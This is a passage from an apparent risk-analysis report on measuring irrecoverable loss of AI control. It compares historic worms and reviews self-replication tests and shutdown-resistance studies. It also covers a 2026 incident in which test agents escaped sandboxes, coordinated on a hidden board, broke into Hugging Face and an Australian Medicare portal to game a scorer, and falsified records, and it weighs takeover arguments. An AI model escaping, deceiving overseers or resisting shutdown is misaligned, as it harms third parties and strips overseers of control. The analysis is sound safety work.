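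Stuxnet had a much narrower purpose. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) explains that the worm's creators wanted to reprogram industrial equipment and hide the changes from its operators. The security company Symantec traced 12,000 infections to five organisations in Iran, but by the end of September 2010 the worm had reached more than 100,000 computers worldwide, according to MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011). Its creators had tried to limit the spread by allowing an infected flash drive to infect only three computers and by setting the worm to stop spreading after 24 June 2012. Unlike Morris's recall message, an expiry date works even if the network is clogged or the author has lost contact, but it doesn't remove existing copies.

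WannaCry locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries in May 2017, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the UK's National Audit Office. A security researcher activated a kill switch in the code the day it appeared, but this did not unlock files, and variants kept circulating. One halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in August 2018.

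NotPetya followed in June 2017, hidden in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware but permanently destroyed data. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The worm also hit multinational companies such as the shipping firm Maersk, and the US government put the damage at more than $10 billion. It had no central kill switch, so companies disconnected their networks and rebuilt thousands of computers. It is unclear whether the attackers lost control of how far it spread or didn't care.

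| Worm | Author's aim | Spread | Did the author lose control? | Did others halt it? | Is every copy gone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris (1988) | Expose weak security | Up to 6,000 computers within hours | Yes | Yes, mostly within two days | Apparently, after about a month |
| SQL Slammer (2003) | Unknown | At least 75,000 computers, most within ten minutes | Yes, as soon as it was out | Too late to limit the spread | Probably, after as long as 20 years |
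| Conficker (2008) | Build a botnet | Over 7 million addresses within a year | Yes, when defenders shut the authors out | No, but they blocked most of its instructions | No, nearly a million infected machines after six years |
| Stuxnet (2010) | Sabotage industrial equipment | Over 100,000 computers by September 2010 | At least over where it spread | Partly, and it had an expiry date | Unknown |
| WannaCry (2017) | Collect ransoms | Over 200,000 computers | Probably | Yes, the same day for the original version | No, variants persisted |
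| NotPetya (2017) | Damage Ukraine, according to Western governments | Companies in many countries | Possibly | Yes, mostly by disconnecting networks | Unknown |

### What counts as a loss

The rate of loss among these six worms is high or low depending on which outcome an analyst counts. Authors lost control of at least three and possibly all six. Other people halted or contained most of them, but usually only after they had spread. Complete removal was rare. Every copy of the Morris worm seems to have disappeared within weeks, and Slammer is the only other good candidate for complete removal.

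In the definition of irrecoverable loss, this choice corresponds to the group P, the deadline D and what people have to achieve. Even the Morris worm was an irrecoverable loss if P is its author alone, but it clearly wasn't if P also includes everyone who helped. Whether Conficker counts depends on the deadline. Defenders organised about two months after its release, but its authors still got some updates through after the 90 days used in the earlier example. With a two-year deadline, Conficker would count as contained. Strictly, the definition depends on the chance of recovery, R(t), not on how one outbreak turned out.

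Copies of software can also survive because people choose not to remove them. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some Internet providers thought the disabled Conficker botnet was too harmless to be worth cleaning up, which may explain much of its long survival.

Removing every copy could matter more for an AI system than it did for Conficker. A computer infected with Conficker mostly waits when it has no instructions, so shutting out the authors made the botnet far less dangerous. A copy of a capable AI system might keep acting without instructions. Blocking its author's messages would then not contain it, and people would have to find the copies or cut them off from everything they could affect.

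### The missing denominator

Even with an agreed outcome, an analyst can't calculate a frequency from the six cases without knowing how many self-copying programs could have escaped, including those that failed or that their authors stopped.

Those programs rarely become famous. The Rendon Group mentions at least three other malicious programs that used the same Windows flaw before Conficker did. One of them, Gimmiv, infected a small number of computers in Vietnam and Malaysia. Successful recalls are also easy to miss. Around 1980, researchers at Xerox PARC built worms that did useful work on idle computers. One malfunctioned overnight and crashed machines around the building, and the researchers stopped it with a built-in emergency command. This rare case of authors regaining control is on record mainly because they wrote about it.

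Histories of computing could greatly overstate how often worms escape their authors' control if they mention escapes more often than failures. Suppose people release 1,000 worms, and 50 escape and spread widely. If the histories mention 80% of those 50 but only about 1% of the other 950, a reader will find roughly 40 escapes and 10 failures, which suggests an escape rate of about 80% when the true rate is 5%.

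The record could also be missing successful escapes. Moore and colleagues note that a more sophisticated worm than Slammer might have stopped sending traffic once it had infected every vulnerable computer. It could then have stayed dormant on more than 75,000 machines, many of which nobody would ever have identified. The quieter an escape is, the less likely it is to be recorded and the harder it would be to reverse.

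To get a usable rate, researchers would have to choose the programs before knowing what became of them. A security company could take every self-copying program it first receives in a given year and follow each for five years, recording whether the author could still control it, when it stopped spreading and whether any copies remained. Laboratories that build such programs in isolation could add the ones that never got out. The sample would also have to be much larger than six, because even if the six worms were a random sample and copies of four had survived for years, the true survival rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 96%.

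Better data on worms would help estimate how often people regain control after an escape, but not how often escapes happen. Most worm authors release their programs on purpose, whereas an AI developer would usually be trying to prevent an escape. In the invented event tree, the data could inform the probability that recovery fails, but not the rate of 0.01 escape attempts per developer-year. To estimate that rate, developers would have to count the attempts and record how long they ran systems that had the means to escape but didn't try.

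### Adjusting for AI

The most important difference in people's favour is size. Slammer took up 376 bytes and fitted into a single network packet. The one-terabyte model in the earlier copying example is about 2.7 billion times as large. If each copy had to send a full set of weights, taking 2.2 hours each time, 16.2 doublings would take 36 hours, whereas Slammer could have completed them in 2.3 minutes. The system would probably run out of suitable computers first, because large models need expensive specialised chips. The owners of those chips pay for the electricity and may notice unexplained work.

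Scarce hardware could also reduce the number of people who have to cooperate to stop an escaped system. Conficker's defenders managed to block addresses, which required a limited number of organisations, but failed at the clean-up, which required millions of computer owners to clean their machines. Stopping an AI system that could run only in large data centres would be more like blocking addresses, but it would become more like the clean-up if a smaller version could run on ordinary office computers.

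An AI system's large size is less reassuring if the system doesn't need to spread widely. One copy on a rented server could do a great deal over the Internet, and finding one server among millions may be harder than noticing an outbreak. If the weights were already public, the system could have a new computer download them from an ordinary website, which would attract less attention than a terabyte leaving a developer's network.

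An AI system could be harder to stop than these worms mainly because it could adapt. Slammer kept using the same flaw, so one simple filter could block it everywhere. Conficker was harder to fight because its authors watched the defenders and rewrote the program, increasing the number of daily addresses 200-fold. Conficker stopped improving once the defenders shut its authors out. An AI system able to revise its own methods could keep improving without its developer, and might do in an hour what took Conficker's authors weeks.

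A worm that loses computers can replace them only by finding others with the same flaws. An AI system might also earn or steal money, rent hardware under a false name or persuade someone to help it. Finding out how well current systems can do these things requires tests of self-replication, since worms don't provide that evidence.

If people notice a large system's escape early, its size and need for hardware probably matter more than its ability to adapt, so the history of worms may make recovery look harder than it would be. The people trying to regain control lose this advantage the longer the system remains free, because it has more time to acquire resources and hardware gets cheaper. Since nobody knows how quickly that would happen, an analyst shouldn't turn the worm record into a single adjusted probability. The record still gives developers a reason to build in ways to stop a system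 before they release it, because Morris's attempt to stop his worm after its release came too late.

### Malware that consults a language model

In 2025, security researchers began to report malicious programs that use a language model while they run. In July, Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, which used a model hosted on the site Hugging Face to write commands for collecting information from a victim's computer. In November, Google described PromptFlux, an experimental program designed to rewrite its own code using Google's Gemini model so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it. Google disabled the associated accounts and found that the program could not, at the time, break into a network.

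These programs are small and can adapt somewhat, so they weaken the contrast between worms and AI systems. But neither program carries the model with it. Each depends on a company that can refuse its requests, which gives defenders a central point of control, like the addresses that Conficker needed. The program might keep running after the company cut it off, but it could no longer adapt.

Openly released models can remove that point of control. Researchers at New York University built a ransomware prototype, PromptLock, that used an open-weight OpenAI model, which can run on hardware that its user controls. The comparison would change much more if a program could carry such a model to the computers it infected, run it there and use it to find new ways to spread. Defenders would then face a worm that could adapt after they had shut out its authors, and they could no longer count on scarce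 hardware to slow it.

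## What have tests and incidents with AI systems shown so far?

Researchers have directly tested whether AI systems can obtain new hardware, copy themselves onto it and keep running. In 2026, AI agents broke out of real test environments, which provides some evidence of how quickly people notice and stop such breakouts.

### Copying itself and staying running

In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests by Black and colleagues that divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of the system that holds them, starting copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running. The team tested five models on 86 tasks in 20 families. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success in 15 families when given ten tries at each task, or in nine if only the hardest versions counted.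 Models could rent computers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep their copies running. The team concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gave a success rate of about 60% on its self-replication tests, up from 5% in 2023. Models have improved a lot since the report, so current ones can do at least this well.

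Lasting copies matter most for irrecoverable loss, because a copy that people can easily remove leaves R(t), the chance that the best permitted plan succeeds, close to 1. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examines whether agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without people's knowledge or permission. According to URIBurner's summary of the assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against people trying to shut them down. The assessment excluded ways in which AI might undermine human control indirectly, so it provides little evidence about a gradual loss.

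### Accepting shutdown

In 2025 the research group Palisade gave models simple maths problems and warned them that their computer might shut down before they finished. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, interfered with the shutdown and kept working. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models had received two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told the models that the shutdown took priority, the interference stopped.

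Palisade then tested more models with clearer instructions. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish report that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes interfered with shutdown even when explicitly instructed not to. The highest rate in any condition was 97%, but the rates varied a lot with small changes in wording.

Unclear instructions therefore explain some of the failures, but probably not all. Determination to finish a task could be enough to cause the interference, as the theory of shutdown resistance predicts, so the results don't show that models want to survive. For the metric, whether the interference works matters more than the motive. In these tests the model could access the shutdown mechanism, but a developer can also cut the power from outside.

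### The July break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious incident so far also happened because agents persisted in trying to finish a task. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software weaknesses, running them as agents in isolated environments with some safeguards turned off. The agents escaped these environments, reached the internet and broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, with some help from agents running GPT-5.6 Sol.

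METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count roughly 1,200 agents that communicated on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve. They attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They already had the answers they needed but wrongly assumed the scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198.

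The dates show where the response was slow. They come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, except the date Hugging Face cut the agents off, which comes from Wijk and colleagues.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training begin leaving one another messages and reach the internet. An internal team notices around the end of this period |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads responders to the agents. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
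| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software service, and takes it offline |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and within about a day agents are communicating and online again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on the 13th |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in. OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to ask whether its own data are affected |
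| 19–20 July | An alert prompts OpenAI to investigate. It connects its agents to the break-in and starts containing them |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the models involved and locks away their weights |

The alert that started OpenAI's response came 11 days after the agents regained internet access. In the earlier response-window example, detection took 12 hours on average and people were too late 32% of the time. If detection took 11 days on average, they would be too late 87% of the time. One incident can't establish an average, but this one suggests that 12 hours is optimistic.

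The steps after detection were also weak. People had seen warning signs in May and June, but the staff on call in June decided against a halt, and the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. A single probability of detection would not capture this, because some people at the company had detected the problem and others had not.

The agents' failures were also correlated. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board quickly joined the attack once it began. All 700 agents could use each discovery, so together they were closer to one large attempt than to 700 small ones. The attack also left behind material that halting every instance would not have removed. On 19 July, agents running a different model found this material and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system.

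About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done. The cases the investigators found were small trials meant for the scorer, not for people. But reviewers estimating R(t) during an emergency would rely on the same kind of record.

This evidence is unusually good for the field, but it has gaps. The investigators focused mostly on 7–13 July and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of how OpenAI detected and contained the agents is the company's own. OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour. Even if that is right, the models a developer tests internally may be its most capable, and in this case they had the weakest safeguards.

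### The Medicare breach and the wider record

OpenAI found an earlier breach only because it reviewed old records after July. On 18 June, one of its agents had entered an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

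OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August and emailed the Australian government on 10 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The email went to a public inbox, and the agency responsible told Australia's cyber-intelligence service five days later. OpenAI sent the email 84 days after the breach. It had taken about two months of that time to discover the breach, and a reporting deadline like California's would have started only then.

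OpenAI's published accounts allow a rough classification of five incidents. The judgements about level and recovery are new and don't come from the company.

| Incident | Level | Time to detection | Did people regain control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents communicate and go online during training, from 12 May | Instances, and partly the developer's oversight | About two weeks, but the news didn't reach everyone who needed it | Not until 5 July, and then only briefly |
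| Breach of the Medicare portal, 18 June | Instances | About two months | There was apparently nothing left to stop |
| Takeover of an internal service, 26 June | Instances | One day for the first alert, nine for its extent | Yes, for about three days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Instances | At most two days for Hugging Face, nine for OpenAI | Yes, Hugging Face cut them off |
| Takeover of an OpenAI research cluster, 19 July | Instances | Same day | Yes, though shutting down every related model took ten days |

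None of these comes close to an irrecoverable loss. The published timelines describe stolen passwords and data, but no copies of a model's weights running on outside machines. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time by halting its own computers, so R(t) stayed close to 1, even during the weeks when nobody was trying to stop them. R(t) would have been much lower if the agents had used their days online to move the weights to outside machines.

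The table covers only one company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions similar escapes at Anthropic and dozens of other incidents that METR documented across the major developers. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the worst ones. As with the worms, calculating a rate would also require a count of the agents that caused no incident.

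### Low risk, but for how long?

Anthropic regularly assesses the danger from its own models, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, separates threats that people could reverse from those they could not. According to the report, safeguards would likely prevent catastrophic harm of either kind from models used inside the company if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, but prevention is only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is pervasive and unknown. Anthropic also raised its overall rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

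Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher. They call their review fairly lightweight. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

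The low rating relied on the models' limits, and a developer loses that protection when it trains a better model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks after its first review, covers the risks of AI systems that automate AI research. It again agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The February and July assessments are therefore poor evidence about the December models.

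### A score for loss of control

A developer would ideally measure the danger of a new model before using it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, propose a score for this. They divide the risk into three factors: misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. The factors cover 13 aspects, such as power-seeking, cyber capability and deception, which the team measures with 29 sets of tasks. Each factor gets a value between 0 and 1, and the score is their product:

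score = motive × capability × evasion.

The score multiplies three factors, so a model with hypothetical values of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4 would score 0.11. A low value on any one factor keeps the score low, which makes sense if a model needs all three to cause trouble. The 13 models in the study, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 0.06 and 0.17. More capable models did not always score higher. Most models were good at recognising the situation they were in, with an average of 0.71, but much less inclined to sabotage controls, with an average of 0.21.

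To check the score, the team wrote 20 risky scenarios with 20 variations each, or 400 simulated cases. A model failed a case if it completed the harmful objective and GPT-4.1, another model, missed this when reading the record afterwards. Across the 13 models, the correlation between score and failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.54 and 0.95. For individual pairs of a model and a scenario, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation.

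These results show that short, cheap tests can predict how models behave in longer simulations. A developer could use the score to decide which models need closer study. The team also used the score to choose what to correct in one model, and lowered that model's failure rate from 32% to 22% with targeted training and monitoring.

But the study can't show that the score predicts real loss of control, because the outcome is a simulation designed by the same team. Each scenario combines one motive, one capability and one form of evasion from the list of 13 aspects. The tests cover the same aspects, so some correlation with the outcome is almost guaranteed. In one scenario the model was explicitly instructed to keep a secret copy of malicious code, so a failure there partly reflects obedience. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations are no substitute for real events and call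 for more realistic simulations.

A bigger gap for an irrecoverable-loss metric is that nobody in the simulations tries to halt, retrain or contain the model, because the monitor reads the record only after the model has finished. The score therefore covers attempts and detection but not recovery. It also isn't a probability, so a score of 0.17 doesn't mean a 17% chance of anything. A better check would be to score models before deployment, then see whether those with high scores cause more incidents per million hours of use. The July incident suggests that such a check might show that the list of five motives should include cheating a scorer, although curiosity, defined as exploring beyond the authorised task, comes close.

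### What a clean record proves

There is no publicly known case of humans irrecoverably losing control of a dangerous AI system. This is more reassuring the longer developers have been running systems that could have caused such a loss.

Suppose that such losses happen independently and at a constant rate of λ per developer-year. The chance of seeing none in T developer-years is then e^(−λT). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, known as the 95% upper bound, is the one that would leave only a 5% chance of seeing no losses:

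e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T.

If five developers each ran for three years without a loss, the upper bound on the rate of loss would be 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2 per developer-year. Their record couldn't rule out an average of one irrecoverable loss every five developer-years. The American guideline for a large early release from a nuclear reactor is 10⁻⁵ a year. Showing that the rate of loss is below that would take 3 ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 300,000 developer-years without a loss, or 30,000 years for ten developers.

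| True rate per developer-year | Chance of a clean record over 15 developer-years |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 22% |
| 0.0033 (the invented event tree) | 95% |
| 0.00001 | 99.99% |

A clean record is therefore nearly as likely if losses occur once every 300 years as if they occur once every 100,000 years, so it hardly helps a regulator tell the two rates apart. Even the bound of 0.2 rests on favorable assumptions. If models have changed so much that only the latest year counts, the five developers have five relevant developer-years and the bound rises to 0.6. If half of all losses would go unnoticed, as a dormant copy might, the original bound doubles to 0.4.

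Failed escapes are more common than irrecoverable losses, but an analyst shouldn't estimate the risk of loss by combining their frequency with a recovery rate meant for a system that is trying to get away for good. The invented event tree assumed 0.01 escape attempts per developer-year, with recovery failing in 23% of them. OpenAI's agents broke out at least four times in about two months. If recovery had a 23% chance of failing each time, four breakouts would have had a 65% chance of causing at least one irrecoverable loss. None occurred, which is weak evidence that these breakouts were easier to recover from than the event tree assumed. This is plausible because the agents were trying to cheat on a test and still ran on OpenAI's own machines.

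A developer can study harder recoveries by staging them with models it has deliberately trained to escape from a sealed facility. If real escape attempts happened 0.01 times a year, the developer would need to show that recovery fails less than once in 1,000 attempts to keep the annual risk below 10⁻⁵. That would take about 3,000 successful exercises in a row, which is far more practical than waiting 300,000 years. If attempts happened four times a year, it would take 1.2 million exercises. The exercises would also have to be as hard as a real escape, and a model that recognised an exercise could let itself be caught.

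## How far is lost control from ultimate harm?

Staged escapes could show how often people fail to regain control, but not how much harm follows. Nuclear regulators have an estimate of this next step for reactors, a 3% chance that a worst-case release promptly kills a given neighbour. The AI counterpart would be the chance of ultimate harm, meaning mass death or the permanent disempowerment of humanity, given that people have irrecoverably lost control of a system. The House of Lords Library notes that the impact would depend on the system's powers and objectives, which suggests that one figure would not apply to all systems.

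### What still has to happen

For lost control to lead to ultimate harm, the system has to keep running. Even one that people can't stop might run out of money for its servers. The system's aims or side effects also have to be harmful. It has to gain enough power to do harm on a huge scale, perhaps by hacking, earning money, persuading people to work for it, or taking over automated factories and weapons. Finally, human resistance has to fail.

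Loss of control here means that people have no workable plan to halt, retrain or contain the system within a set deadline and cost ceiling. They may still succeed later or at greater cost. Even while the system stays free, they can protect what it might attack, for instance by fixing software flaws or screening orders for materials that could go into a biological weapon.

The July break-in at Hugging Face didn't get far along the path from lost control to ultimate harm. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents' weights never left OpenAI's computers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion largely with its own AI-based defences, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

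### The case that extinction is nearly certain

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that a misaligned superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. A superintelligence is an AI system that substantially surpasses people in every capacity, including economic, scientific and military ones. Both reviewed *The Problem* (Bensinger, Howe and colleagues, 2025), a statement of this view by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit.

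The argument rests on motive and ability. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer rivals. People use resources and could build a competing superintelligence, so a system pursuing some unrelated goal would have reason to remove them. Heat and waste from its construction projects might also kill them unintentionally. On ability, Bensinger and colleagues suggest imagining, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, doing about 200 years of thinking in a week. Experiments would slow them down, but people would still be like an 11th-century army facing a modern one.

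MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively. That figure allows for the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence, so their estimate if someone does build one must be at least as high.

The argument about ability is strong if the system surpasses everyone at everything. The argument about motive is weaker, because training might not produce goals that are indifferent to people. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, mentions that developers might have enough control over a system's goals to ensure it has minimal respect for humans, or that training might instil limits on the means it uses.

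### Carlsmith's premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The first three concern whether people can build powerful systems that plan and pursue goals, whether they have strong incentives to do so, and whether misaligned versions are much easier to build than aligned ones yet still attractive to deploy. The other three cover what happens next.

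| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% |

Multiplying all six gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

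In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises.

Carlsmith's estimate is no higher than 40% partly because a system that seeks power may fail to get it. A disaster costing $1 trillion might lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. But competition could keep people using dangerous systems even after such a disaster, as they have kept burning fossil fuels, so he doesn't put the estimate lower. Carlsmith also describes an outcome between recovery and total loss of power, in which people can't remove a system, or won't accept the consequences of removing it, and end up sharing power with it. By then the situation would probably be dire, and the arrangement might not last.

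Multiplying the last two figures gives 38%, the chance of catastrophe from all misaligned systems together once they have done $1 trillion of damage. The chance after any one irrecoverable loss could be much lower. If there were 20 such losses by 2070, all independent and equally dangerous, an overall chance of 38% would mean about 2.4% for each. A dormant copy might also never do any damage.

Carlsmith warns readers to hold the numbers very lightly, and low and high inputs gave totals from about 1% to 40%. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the premises concern whether people avoid a catastrophe, not whether they reach a state where one is extremely unlikely, and that this may bias estimates downwards. The distinction matters when the loss of control is permanent, because the risk accumulates. An uncontrolled system with a 1% chance each year of causing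 ultimate harm has a nearly 40% chance of causing it over 50 years, so any estimate also needs a time limit.

### Capability without power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to contain most failures. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They think AI capabilities will probably keep growing, but that people can prevent capable systems from gaining catastrophic power. They propose safeguards familiar from other industries, including giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring it, and adding circuit-breakers. They also want to strengthen the likely targets of an attack, which helps against both human and AI attackers.

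They treat an agent that escapes and copies itself as a case of misalignment, and they call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They decline to quantify such risks because there is no useful group of past cases and no precise model.

They argue that a system would have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. This is persuasive when people give a system power, but less so when the system takes it. The agents in the July incident were still being tested, and nobody had trusted them with access to Hugging Face. The essay also leaves out military AI, where failures could be especially deadly.

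Critics dispute its other assumptions too. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that control is enough without alignment and that speculative risks deserve lower priority. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* argues that events have refuted these predictions or soon will. Superhuman persuasion would matter here because a system with no factories of its own needs people to act for it. In September 2026, after the break-in, Kapoor and Narayanan's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* presented their position as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

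### What a weak escape would show

All three views allow for a weak system that escapes and does limited damage. The table partly infers what each would predict.

| View | A weak system escapes | A superintelligence escapes |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | A limited mishap | Almost certain extinction if its goals are wrong |
| Carlsmith | People probably correct it and learn from it, though removing unknown copies could be hard | Serious danger, depending on its lead and on the opposition |
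| Narayanan and Kapoor | An accident that ordinary defences contain | They doubt that AI can meaningfully surpass people who use AI themselves |

A harmless escape by a weak system can't settle the disagreement. Bensinger and colleagues warn that some observers dismiss the danger too soon because early systems are bad at deception and similar skills. Carlsmith adds that more capable systems can better predict which attempts people will catch, so warnings may become rarer even if alignment hasn't improved. A moderately capable system that people couldn't remove would be more informative, because they could watch whether its influence grew or shrank.

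The chance of ultimate harm varies enormously between systems. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this, and each probability assumes that the steps to its left have happened.

| System | Keeps running | Harmful aims or effects | Gains enough power | Resistance fails | Ultimate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.000006 |
| System as good as a team of experts | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.005 |
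| Superintelligence | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

If 98.9% of losses involve weak agents, 1% involve expert-level systems and 0.1% involve superintelligences, the average chance of ultimate harm is about 0.09% per loss. If the shares shift to 90%, 9% and 1%, the average rises to 0.85%, nearly ten times as high, even if the number of losses stays the same. A metric that counted every loss equally would not show this increase.

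### A size condition for AI

The floor H screens out minor cases in the AI metric, as the word "large" does in the nuclear one. The AI metric also requires a way to measure h(S, t), the greatest harm an unstopped system could do. The method below is again a new construction.

The distance between lost control and ultimate harm depends partly on whether the escaped system can grow. Suppose that each escaped copy costs $1,000 a month to run and earns $1,500, so it can pay for 1.5 copies the next month. If defenders delete 20% of the copies each month, the number of copies changes by a factor of 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 a month, and 40 copies become about 360 in a year. If each copy earns only $1,100, the factor is 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, and the 40 copies fall to about nine in a year, so a modest difference in skill can decide whether the system spreads or dies out.

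Growth isn't enough by itself, since a system could multiply for years and only send spam, while a single copy might help design a pathogen. An analyst would have to measure

- skills that could cause mass harm, such as hacking, weapon design, persuasion and AI research
- the ability to gain money, hardware and copies faster than people remove them
- the access the system already has
- the strength of society's defences at the time.

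Access can make even an unremarkable system dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an agent that controls almost every consumer device and could cause catastrophic data loss. Stix and colleagues likewise focus on where people deploy a system, what resources it can reach and what it has permission to do, because researchers understand these better than its capabilities and tendencies.

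The list excludes the system's aims because tests can't yet establish them reliably. Assuming harmful aims is safer, although the count will then include some systems that would never have hurt anyone.

The floor, H, also needs a value. The $1.4 billion boundary that Stix and colleagues use is too low, because a weak system that caused one expensive outage would count. Human extinction would be too high, because it would exclude a system that could kill millions. The nuclear precedent suggests setting H where mass death or a takeover first becomes possible. Systems above that floor would still differ greatly in how much harm they could do, so a regulator should report losses of control in a few classes of potential harm.

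A system's size can also change after people lose control of it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a "misalignment cycle", in which misaligned agents doing AI research build increasingly capable misaligned successors. The estimate for a system that does AI research should therefore include what it could build. Defences can weaken too. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that wars in which great powers don't fight each other could make it harder to detect and contain a misaligned system, though the evidence for this is thin. A system might then exceed the floor only in wartime.

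### Harm with control intact

An AI catastrophe could happen even if people never irrecoverably lost control of an AI system. Someone might use an obedient system to make a biological weapon or wage war, or a small group might use one to seize power. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sorts outcomes by whether people control a very powerful AI system and whether it acts in their interests, and it rates an outcome as catastrophic only if the system is misaligned and nobody controls it. That rating is plausible if the people in control want to prevent harm, but not if they intend to cause it.

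The metric also omits losses of control that people reverse. With a 90-day deadline, a system that kills thousands of people on its second day wouldn't count if people had a good chance of containing it by day 80. The metric wouldn't capture mass surveillance, growing inequality or the decline of democracy either, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider more important than catastrophic misalignment if AI is a normal technology.

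If irrecoverable loss of control accounted for 40% of the total risk of an AI catastrophe, making it ten times rarer would reduce the total by only 36%. Some ways of making it rarer could increase the other risks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting powerful AI to a few developers might help contain a superintelligence, but would also concentrate power. A regulator would therefore need to measure misuse and other harms as well as loss of control.

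### Is permanent loss a harm in itself?

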